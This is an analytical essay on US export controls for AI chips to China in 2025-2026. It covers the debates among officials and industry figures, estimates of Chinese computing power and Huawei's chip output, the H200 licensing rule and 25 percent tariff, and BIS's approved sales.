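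The aims that favour sales also interfere with each other. Unless Nvidia absorbs the 25 percent payment to the government, its chips become more expensive relative to Huawei's, which discourages adoption. Bargaining makes supply less reliable. A Chinese company that saw Washington block the H20 in April 2025 and license it four months later has good reason not to build its business around American chips.

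Officials often give two aims for the controls without saying which comes first. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" and to preventing uses that threaten national security. These aims are easy to reconcile when the buyer is a German car maker, but harder when it is Alibaba, a large commercial business that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS had nonetheless approved the sale of 75,000 H200s or comparable AMD chips to Alibaba by May 2026, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

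### What former officials say

Sullivan has continued to support strict chip controls since leaving office in January 2025. Sullivan (2026) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Tech High Ground* that relaxing them would mean "voluntarily surrendering" one of the biggest advantages the United States and its allies have. He rejects the claim that the controls backfired by causing China to build its own chip industry, noting that Chinese leaders had made that a national priority and spent heavily on it before the controls existed. This shows that China would have tried anyway, but not whether the controls made Chinese companies try harder or buy more from domestic suppliers.

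Sullivan's definition of success has changed more than his policy. In 2022 he wanted the largest possible lead. In 2026 he writes that getting ahead of China on some measure would be a failure if it did not make Americans more secure or give them more opportunity. He also says the competition has no end date. Like Lutnick and Sacks, he now wants to spread American digital infrastructure and standards, but he would not sell advanced chips to China to do so.

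He also puts more emphasis on allies, and accuses the Trump administration of undermining cooperation with them. The reason for joint controls is that if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell what an American company cannot, the American company loses a customer and China may be no worse off. BIS recognised this in October 2022, when it described the chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it with a multilateral one if an international export control group adopted suitable rules.

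Kevin Wolf, who was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration under President Obama, argued for a new group of this kind before the 2022 rule came out. *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), which he wrote with Emily Weinstein, proposed an agreement among allies that produce advanced technology. The existing groups were poorly suited to this because their members decide by consensus, and Russia belonged to the most relevant one. But China can buy the technology while allies negotiate. The Biden administration chose to act first in 2022 and bring in the Dutch and Japanese governments afterwards.

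Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has continued to emphasise the controls' military aim. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that H200 sales would help China modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear and cyber capabilities. Pottinger left government in January 2021, before the chip controls existed, so he had no official position on them to change. His testimony shows that the division over sales does not simply follow party lines.

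McGuire's view is also close to the policy of the administration he served. He told CNN that the November 2026 rule was the government's first "good-faith effort" in eighteen months to close gaps in the controls, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*.

### The split in the present administration

In June 2026, five months before that rule, Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge. "That lead is not irreversible, it has to be sustained," he said, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. Because he was talking about equipment, his testimony is weaker evidence of his views on selling finished chips such as the H200.

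Officials were arguing privately about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that US authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted it. At an Oval Office meeting on 5 November, Lutnick reportedly warned that new controls would "start a trade war with China." Bessent, Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted to go ahead.

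Much of this account seems to come from Lutnick's opponents. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims. But Trump confirmed the general disagreement on 16 November, the day the new rule went on display. He told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to do whatever was necessary. He declined to call either wrong (Horsley, *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, 2026). Trump also suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

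Part of the disagreement comes from how the government divides its work. The Commerce Department both promotes American exports and, through BIS, restricts them. Before the November 2026 rule came out, Bessent told a television interviewer that Commerce "has the pen", meaning that other departments could press for a control but not issue one. They got around this by writing the rule themselves and having BIS publish it.

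BIS publicly attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although it carries Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called BIS's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented. He thought the public quarrel sent an unclear signal to businesses, allies and China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. The signal matters to companies because BIS, which resisted the rule, will enforce it and receive the licence applications.

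Bessent's victory still left the administration free to allow sales of some powerful chips to China. On 20 November he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. He had objected to Chinese companies getting access to the newest chips through foreign data centres, which the new rule addressed. Trump said the same day that he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) says Lutnick will testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

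## Does selling AI chips to China strengthen or weaken the US position?

Bessent thinks older Nvidia chips need no further limits. Both his view and the opposite one depend on predictions about how China will respond. Some of these predictions can now be checked against estimates of Chinese chip production and what has happened since Trump agreed to H200 sales nearly a year ago.

### Who argues for what

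Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines that make them. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he reasons from the scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably with more computing power. China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that without American chips it cannot build more powerful models than the United States. He fears that an authoritarian government with the strongest models could gain permanent military superiority.

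Amodei (2026) has since added another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Amodei also rejects Lutnick's idea of making Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Korea Times reports that he expects China to build its own chip industry whatever happens, and thinks American chips would only help China during the years that takes.

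Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because Chinese companies sell cheaper models that threaten its market share, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was thus criticising a backer in January 2026 when he compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports.

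In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, which he considers evidence that the controls work. Officials who favoured H200 sales had worried that Huawei was catching up. McGuire is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and has no obvious commercial interest, though he is defending a policy he worked on in government.

Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, who chair the two House committees investigating Nvidia, also want tighter limits. After the committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel in early December 2026, Moolenaar said the company had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, took a similar position at a hearing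 that week.

Jensen Huang makes the main case for selling in the remarks he prepared for the House committees on 1 December, printed in full in the Business Times' *'I take full responsibility'*. He argues that if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can grow and develop its own standards before expanding abroad. He compares this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. He also argues that a world running on American chips gives Washington more control over who gets the best ones. Huang accepts that national security should rule out some sales, and says America should always get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers.

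Huang owns about 3.5 percent of Nvidia, a stake worth roughly $140 billion in mid-November, based on figures in the Observer. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Officials may also have a financial interest. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren said that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family evidently held some.

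Others care more about how the controls are designed. Kevin Wolf, for example, wanted allies to adopt them jointly. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that the controls should be narrow because many weak chips matter less than a concentration of the few types that can train the most advanced models. A person could accept both arguments and still oppose selling H200s, since narrow controls would cover them.

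Some critics think the controls backfire, either by speeding up Chinese self-reliance or by fuelling conflict. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though Huawei has an obvious interest in persuading customers of this. On conflict, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and start an arms race.

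### Is China short of computing power?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has argued that China isn't short of computing power. In a 2026 podcast interview quoted by ChinaTalk, he said China makes 60 percent or more of the world's "mainstream" chips and has plenty of energy, so it could connect four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk replies that such figures include chips for cars and washing machines, which are useless for training AI models. China makes only about a million AI chips a year.

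ChinaTalk also made two estimates of China's total computing power in spring 2026, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip). One researcher added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and computing power rented from Western companies, and got about 2.7 million. A colleague estimated how much computing power China's chatbots, surveillance systems, training runs and other AI work require, and got 2.8 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

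The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The demand-side study found that the work needed only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, its author assumed that 20 percent of China's chips were working at any given moment and divided by that figure, but considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. That range would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

A later study by the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. US-designed chips would make up about 65 percent of the 2027 figure, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language report on the study. If so, China still depends on American designs for most of its computing power, four years after the first controls.

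These totals are small next to the American ones. The world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and the research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million this year. But China's share is not negligible. In December 2025 Moolenaar proposed capping China's AI computing power at 10 percent of America's. If China had 2.7 million H100-equivalents a few months later, it was probably already over that cap, because the United States would have needed 27 million for China to stay within it.

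The gap is clearer at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Epoch got its figure mostly from satellite images. It measured the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. The cooling estimate was 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. Epoch checked this against the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). It then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation.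 Xataka reports about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

The estimate could be off by a fair amount without changing the conclusion, because Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large. Horinger is growing quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to what may be 141,000 by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will have grown by then too. The comparison leaves out the data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent American chips.

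Chinese companies also describe a shortage. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Such statements could be meant to influence Washington, but an executive who wanted the controls lifted could equally say that they were pointless.

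The evidence therefore favours those who say China is short of computing power, at least compared with the United States. The shortage may be mainly of good chips in the right places. If 80 percent of China's chips really are idle at any moment, it could get more computing power from the chips it has. Money is another constraint. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. McGuire thinks the Chinese companies spend less because they cannot buy the chips. Anthropic thinks they also lack the revenue and capital.

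### How many chips can Huawei make, and how good are they?

In June 2025, the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about 800,000, four times the Commerce Department's figure.

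Even the larger number leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia. On his extreme assumptions, McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch started from different assumptions and got a similar result. Working from the supply of memory, it expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. This is slightly under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

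Individual Chinese chips are weaker too. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, performs about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. That is half the score of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These scores may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, because its software is less mature. Huawei says the Ascend 910C has 76 percent of the H100's computing power, but DeepSeek researchers got about 60 percent of the H100's performance from it.

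Huawei compares better with Nvidia on some measures. The version of its Ascend 950 meant for running trained models has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, against 8 for Nvidia's B300. Epoch assumes that it costs about half as much, which would give buyers about the same bandwidth for their money. Huawei also connects many more chips in one system, with 8,192 in one it plans to build, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that analysts should compare whole systems, since China may not need chips as good as Nvidia's if it can organize enough of them. Epoch agrees that large systems are Huawei's strongest area, but says data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much this matters.

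DeepSeek's experience suggests that training is the hardest part. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More recent evidence is mixed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are starting to be used in training. But when Hugging Face looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, Zhipu AI was the only notable developer it found disclosing the use of Ascend chips. Many developers don't say what they use, so the true number is probably higher.

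Huawei's main problem in 2026 is memory. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and that the stock will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Later, its weaker chips become the larger problem. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, so Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

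This is good evidence for controls on memory and chipmaking machines. It also supports Wolf's argument about allies, since the most advanced machines come from ASML, a Dutch company. It is less useful for deciding whether to sell finished chips, because an official could consistently refuse to sell China memory and machines but still sell it H200s. Under that policy, McGuire and Huang would disagree only about the H200 sales.

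### What half a million H200s would add

Suppose Nvidia sold 500,000 H200s to Chinese companies in a year. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so these would count as 500,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips a year amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.59 each. Nvidia's sales would therefore equal 57 percent of Huawei's annual production, or a little under seven months of output.

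The result depends somewhat on the measure. An H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Epoch estimates that Huawei's mix is 750,000 chips at 1.6 terabytes a second, 430,000 at 3.2 and 320,000 at 4.

| Measure | 500,000 H200s | Huawei's 2026 output | H200s as a share of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 33% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 880,000 | 57% |
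| Total memory speed (terabytes a second) | 2.4 million | 3.9 million | 62% |

Counting chips greatly understates the size of the sale. Relative to Huawei's output, the sale is larger still if chips with foreign memory are excluded. About 990,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips probably use Chinese memory, and together they are equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. Half a million H200s would therefore roughly match the computing power of all the chips Huawei can make this year without foreign memory. The sale would be smaller relative to total Chinese production, because other companies, including Cambricon and Baidu, also make AI chips.

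For Nvidia, the same sale would be about 2 percent of the computing power it produces in 2026. Huang can therefore argue that America would keep nearly all of that computing power, while McGuire can argue that even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot for China. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026, more than three years of Huawei's output at the current rate, but actual sales were far lower.

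### Do American chips displace Chinese ones?

Huang's argument depends on Chinese companies buying H200s in place of Huawei's Ascend chips, which would take sales from Huawei. If they buy H200s in addition to every Ascend chip they can get, Huawei loses no sales and China has more computing power.

In the short run, H200 sales are more likely to add to China's supply of AI chips than to displace Huawei's. McGuire reports that China cannot make enough 910Cs to meet domestic demand, so Huawei can sell all it makes even if China imports H200s. Banning the H200 would not give Huawei more memory for its chips either.

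Huang has a stronger argument about software. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from working with leading AI developers, who push its chips hard and find problems that it then fixes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way if the controls push more Chinese developers onto its chips. Selling those developers H200s might slow this down, since Epoch, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Over several years, the lost experience could hurt Huawei more than the lost sales. Nobody has measured the effect, and Epoch says the process is still at an early stage.

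Nvidia has had little chance to test whether selling chips to China strengthens the US position, because the Chinese government limited purchases. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Because of Chinese restrictions, Nvidia could not sell all the H200s its American licences covered, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion over two quarters. Beijing also told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In May Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market, and in November the company announced that it was no longer shipping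 H200s there.

Beijing's restrictions on the H200 count against predictions on both sides. In December 2025, Huang said China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Beijing restricted the H200 even though it was not degraded. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. China was then allowed to buy the much better H200 and limited those purchases too, though it may have been holding out for Blackwell.

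Chinese officials seem to share Huang's belief that imports would hold back domestic chipmakers. If so, they can limit imports of American chips to a number that relieves the worst shortages without hurting Huawei. Beijing would then partly control the sales, which is a serious problem for the argument that managed sales keep China dependent.

Some evidence supports Huang's worry about Huawei abroad. NDTV reports that Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. But McGuire had found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. A company short of chips at home has few to export, so selling H200s to China could free some of Huawei's chips for customers elsewhere.

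### Would Beijing have pursued self-reliance anyway?

Anthropic agrees with Sullivan that China's push for its own chip industry began before the controls, and points to the Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund. Beijing's more recent limits on H200s support the same view, since they show it still backing domestic chips after Washington relaxed the rules. Little evidence supports the claim that China would stop trying to build its own chip industry if America sold it chips.

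Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The earlier 95 percent share suggests that Chinese companies bought American chips while they could, whatever their government wanted. The controls gave these companies a reason to work with Huawei, which years of industrial policy had failed to do.

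The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips, but it is much harder to say whether they increased supply. The same policies denied SMIC better machines and Huawei foreign memory, which reduced what China could make. Roughly a third of the chips Huawei will produce in 2026 still use foreign memory, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. To determine the overall effect on supply, researchers would need to know how quickly the industry would have grown without controls, and no estimate of this is much better than a guess.

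### Would more chips make Chinese models better?

In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States kept its advantage in computing power. The forecast somewhat overestimated China's progress. The Institute for Progress study estimates that the leading Chinese models are about six and a half months behind.

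The study also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. According to Heffernan's summary of the study, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's embassy has called such accusations unfounded.

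A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling matters equally, as the scaling laws suggest, each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. Doubling China's training power would then cut that lead to about 10 months. If distillation still closed half the gap, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to about five. This estimate is rough because it assumes that past patterns continue and that China can use the extra chips efficiently.

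Anthropic argues that even a month or two gained from hundreds of thousands of chips matters because the effect builds up. Developers use computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and increasingly use AI models to help develop their successors. Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from this policy, and its forecast depends on stopping distillation as well as restricting chips.

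The effect of chip sales also depends on how concentrated the chips are. McGuire calculated that if four Chinese companies shared 3 million H200s equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. By November 2026, Colossus 2 was larger than any of those hypothetical data centres, with well over a million H100-equivalents by Epoch's comparison. A batch of older chips loses value quickly when the largest data centres are growing this fast, which helps the case for managed sales.

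Computing power helps a country build better AI models, and RAND argues that it also lets the country use AI more widely across its economy. A military or a cloud company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same model. The H200's fast memory is especially useful for running models, so a sale that barely changed the ranking of models could still help China use them more widely.

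The general claim that more chips would help Chinese developers is well supported, but how much a particular sale would help is untested. No one has published a comparison of a Chinese developer's models before and after a large delivery of H200s.

### Do the controls make conflict more likely?

The evidence is thinnest for the claim that export controls make war more likely. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 came soon after the US extended the Entity List, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington must be more careful now that Beijing has such tools. This supports the claim that export controls can provoke economic retaliation, but it does not establish that they raise the risk of war.

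Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough technology to defend themselves, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic argues instead that a close race is more dangerous, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Both arguments are plausible but untested.

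The two sides might agree on more if they said how large a lead would be enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that he asked this of people in Washington who wanted stricter controls, and none had a clear answer. Without an answer, officials cannot say how old a chip has to be before it is safe to sell.

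## On what terms did Washington allow H200 chips into China in 2026?

In January 2026 BIS set a limit on the power of chips it would consider licensing for sale to China. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall below the limit, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it. By May BIS had approved the sale of almost 880,000 chips to Chinese companies, but Beijing discouraged them from taking the chips, and only a fraction arrived.

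### From announcement to rule

President Trump announced the policy on social media on 8 December 2025. He said the sales would help American companies stay ahead of Chinese chipmakers by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and promised AMD and Intel the same treatment as Nvidia, according to a passage of the post reproduced by the blog MishTalk. Nvidia soon told Chinese customers that it hoped to start shipping by mid-February, with an initial 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock.

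The post did not change the law, and the presumption of denial still applied to the H200 until 15 January 2026, when BIS's final rule took effect. Since then BIS has offered case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is a chip's working memory, and the bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board.

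The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,832 and 4,800. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is so close to the TPP limit that BIS probably set the limit to fit it. Nvidia's B300 is far above both limits. The rule does not limit how fast chips exchange data with each other, which was half of BIS's test in 2022, but the applicant has to declare the speed.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for restricted companies' sites outside China and Macau. Alibaba might therefore get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, but BIS would probably refuse a licence to send the same chips to an Alibaba site in Malaysia. It would probably also refuse a licence to ship H200s straight from the factory in Taiwan to a Chinese buyer.

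### What an applicant has to prove

The exporter files certifications with BIS. If it neither provides them nor commits to provide them before export, the presumption of denial applies. An application that meets every condition gets a case-by-case review, and the agencies can still refuse it.

The exporter must first tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States and explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. It must then certify, with supporting data, that exports to China will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. This includes new orders, so a licensed exporter may still have to fill a later American order before a Chinese one.

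The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. This is harder to prove because it depends on what the foundry would have made instead. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related manufacturing processes, so Nvidia could not simply argue that the older chip uses capacity that American users do not need.

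The exporter must also provide evidence that its total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the amount it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch. The regulation measures both amounts in aggregate TPP, while BIS's preamble refers to the amount of product shipped, but the two methods give the same result for a single model. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to all its Chinese customers combined. A chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero, so Nvidia could not use this policy to sell another chip made only for China, as the H800 was.

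The exporter also confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or have remote access to the chips. The exporter cannot observe most of this itself, so it has to rely heavily on the buyer. The buyer describes how it screens its customers and physically secures the site, and the exporter passes this information on to BIS.

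If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China, Macau, Russia or five other named places. If the buyer is a Chinese cloud company, the exporter could have to name nearly every customer that will use the chips.

Such a buyer must also agree not to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, but the condition, read literally, would stop it from publishing those of a model trained on licensed H200s.

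BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but the applications gave it little help in deciding where to look. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as "low".

In the last step before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory tests a sample that it chooses from the batch. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory for any reason, and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they choose another.

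The regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter stated. The test cannot show who will use the chip in China. The White House called the testing a "security review", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, and a Bureau of Industry and Security press release says it verifies a product's "performance and security".

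BIS expected the policy to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Completing the foundry certification carefully would take an exporter far longer.

### The 25 percent payment

The chips are tested in US laboratories, so they have to pass through American customs, where the government collects its 25 percent. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed the proclamation that set this tariff, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to certain advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

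The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that the proclamation bars importers from reclaiming the tariff when they later export the chips, as they often can with other goods. An H200 for a Chinese customer arrives from Taiwan, incurs the tariff, is tested and leaves under a BIS licence. The government may receive less than 25 percent of the sale price, because the tariff applies to the chip's value on arrival and the Chinese customer may pay more.

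Critics say this amounts to an export tax. According to heise online's *AI Chips for China*, the Supreme Court has treated charges that "directly burden the export process" as illegal under the constitutional ban on export taxes. Fritz (2026) argues in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* that the combination of licensing, compulsory testing and import duty achieves what the Constitution prohibits. Sending the chips through the United States may strengthen the critics' case, because an H200 that leaves from an American laboratory is clearly exported from a US state, unlike an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan.

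Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also argues that revenue-sharing conditions break the Export Control Reform Act's ban on application fees, because they apply to the sales the licences authorise. It says rival chipmakers, cloud providers, AI companies and American customers with delayed orders might be able to sue.

The reply is that the charge is an import tariff. The importer owes it when the chips enter the United States, even if they never go on to China, and owes nothing for applying for a licence. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* suggests that courts would probably scrutinise a tariff less than a direct cut of Nvidia's sales.

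This reply explains the form of the charge better than its purpose, because Section 232 concerns imports that threaten national security, while the tariff exempts chips for many American uses and falls on chips that are about to leave. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Trump had first sought 25 percentage points more, or 50 percent, and Nvidia had negotiated it down, according to News' *Nvidia CEO faces 11 hours of closed-door questioning by lawmakers* (2026). If his account is right, the 25 percent rate was part of the price of permission to export, which would help anyone challenging the charge. But the account is second-hand and comes from a critic of the sales.

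### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast used his powers as the House committee's chair to release its records on AI chips for China. They show that by 11 May BIS had approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that companies had asked to sell. The approved chips were 579,868 Nvidia H200s and 300,000 AMD chips.

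The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. It groups subsidiaries with their parent companies, and the figure for other buyers is the total minus the named buyers.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
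| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none |
| Kuaishou | none | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none |
| BYD | 4,000 | none |
| Other buyers | 283,088 | none |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 |

The January rule sets no limit per buyer, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that each licence allowed up to 75,000 chips. BIS seems to have set this limit when it decided the applications. Tencent and ByteDance could get twice as many because both Nvidia and AMD had permission to supply them.

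The approvals were large compared with China's own production. An MI325X has about 1.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the approved chips together equal roughly 976,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

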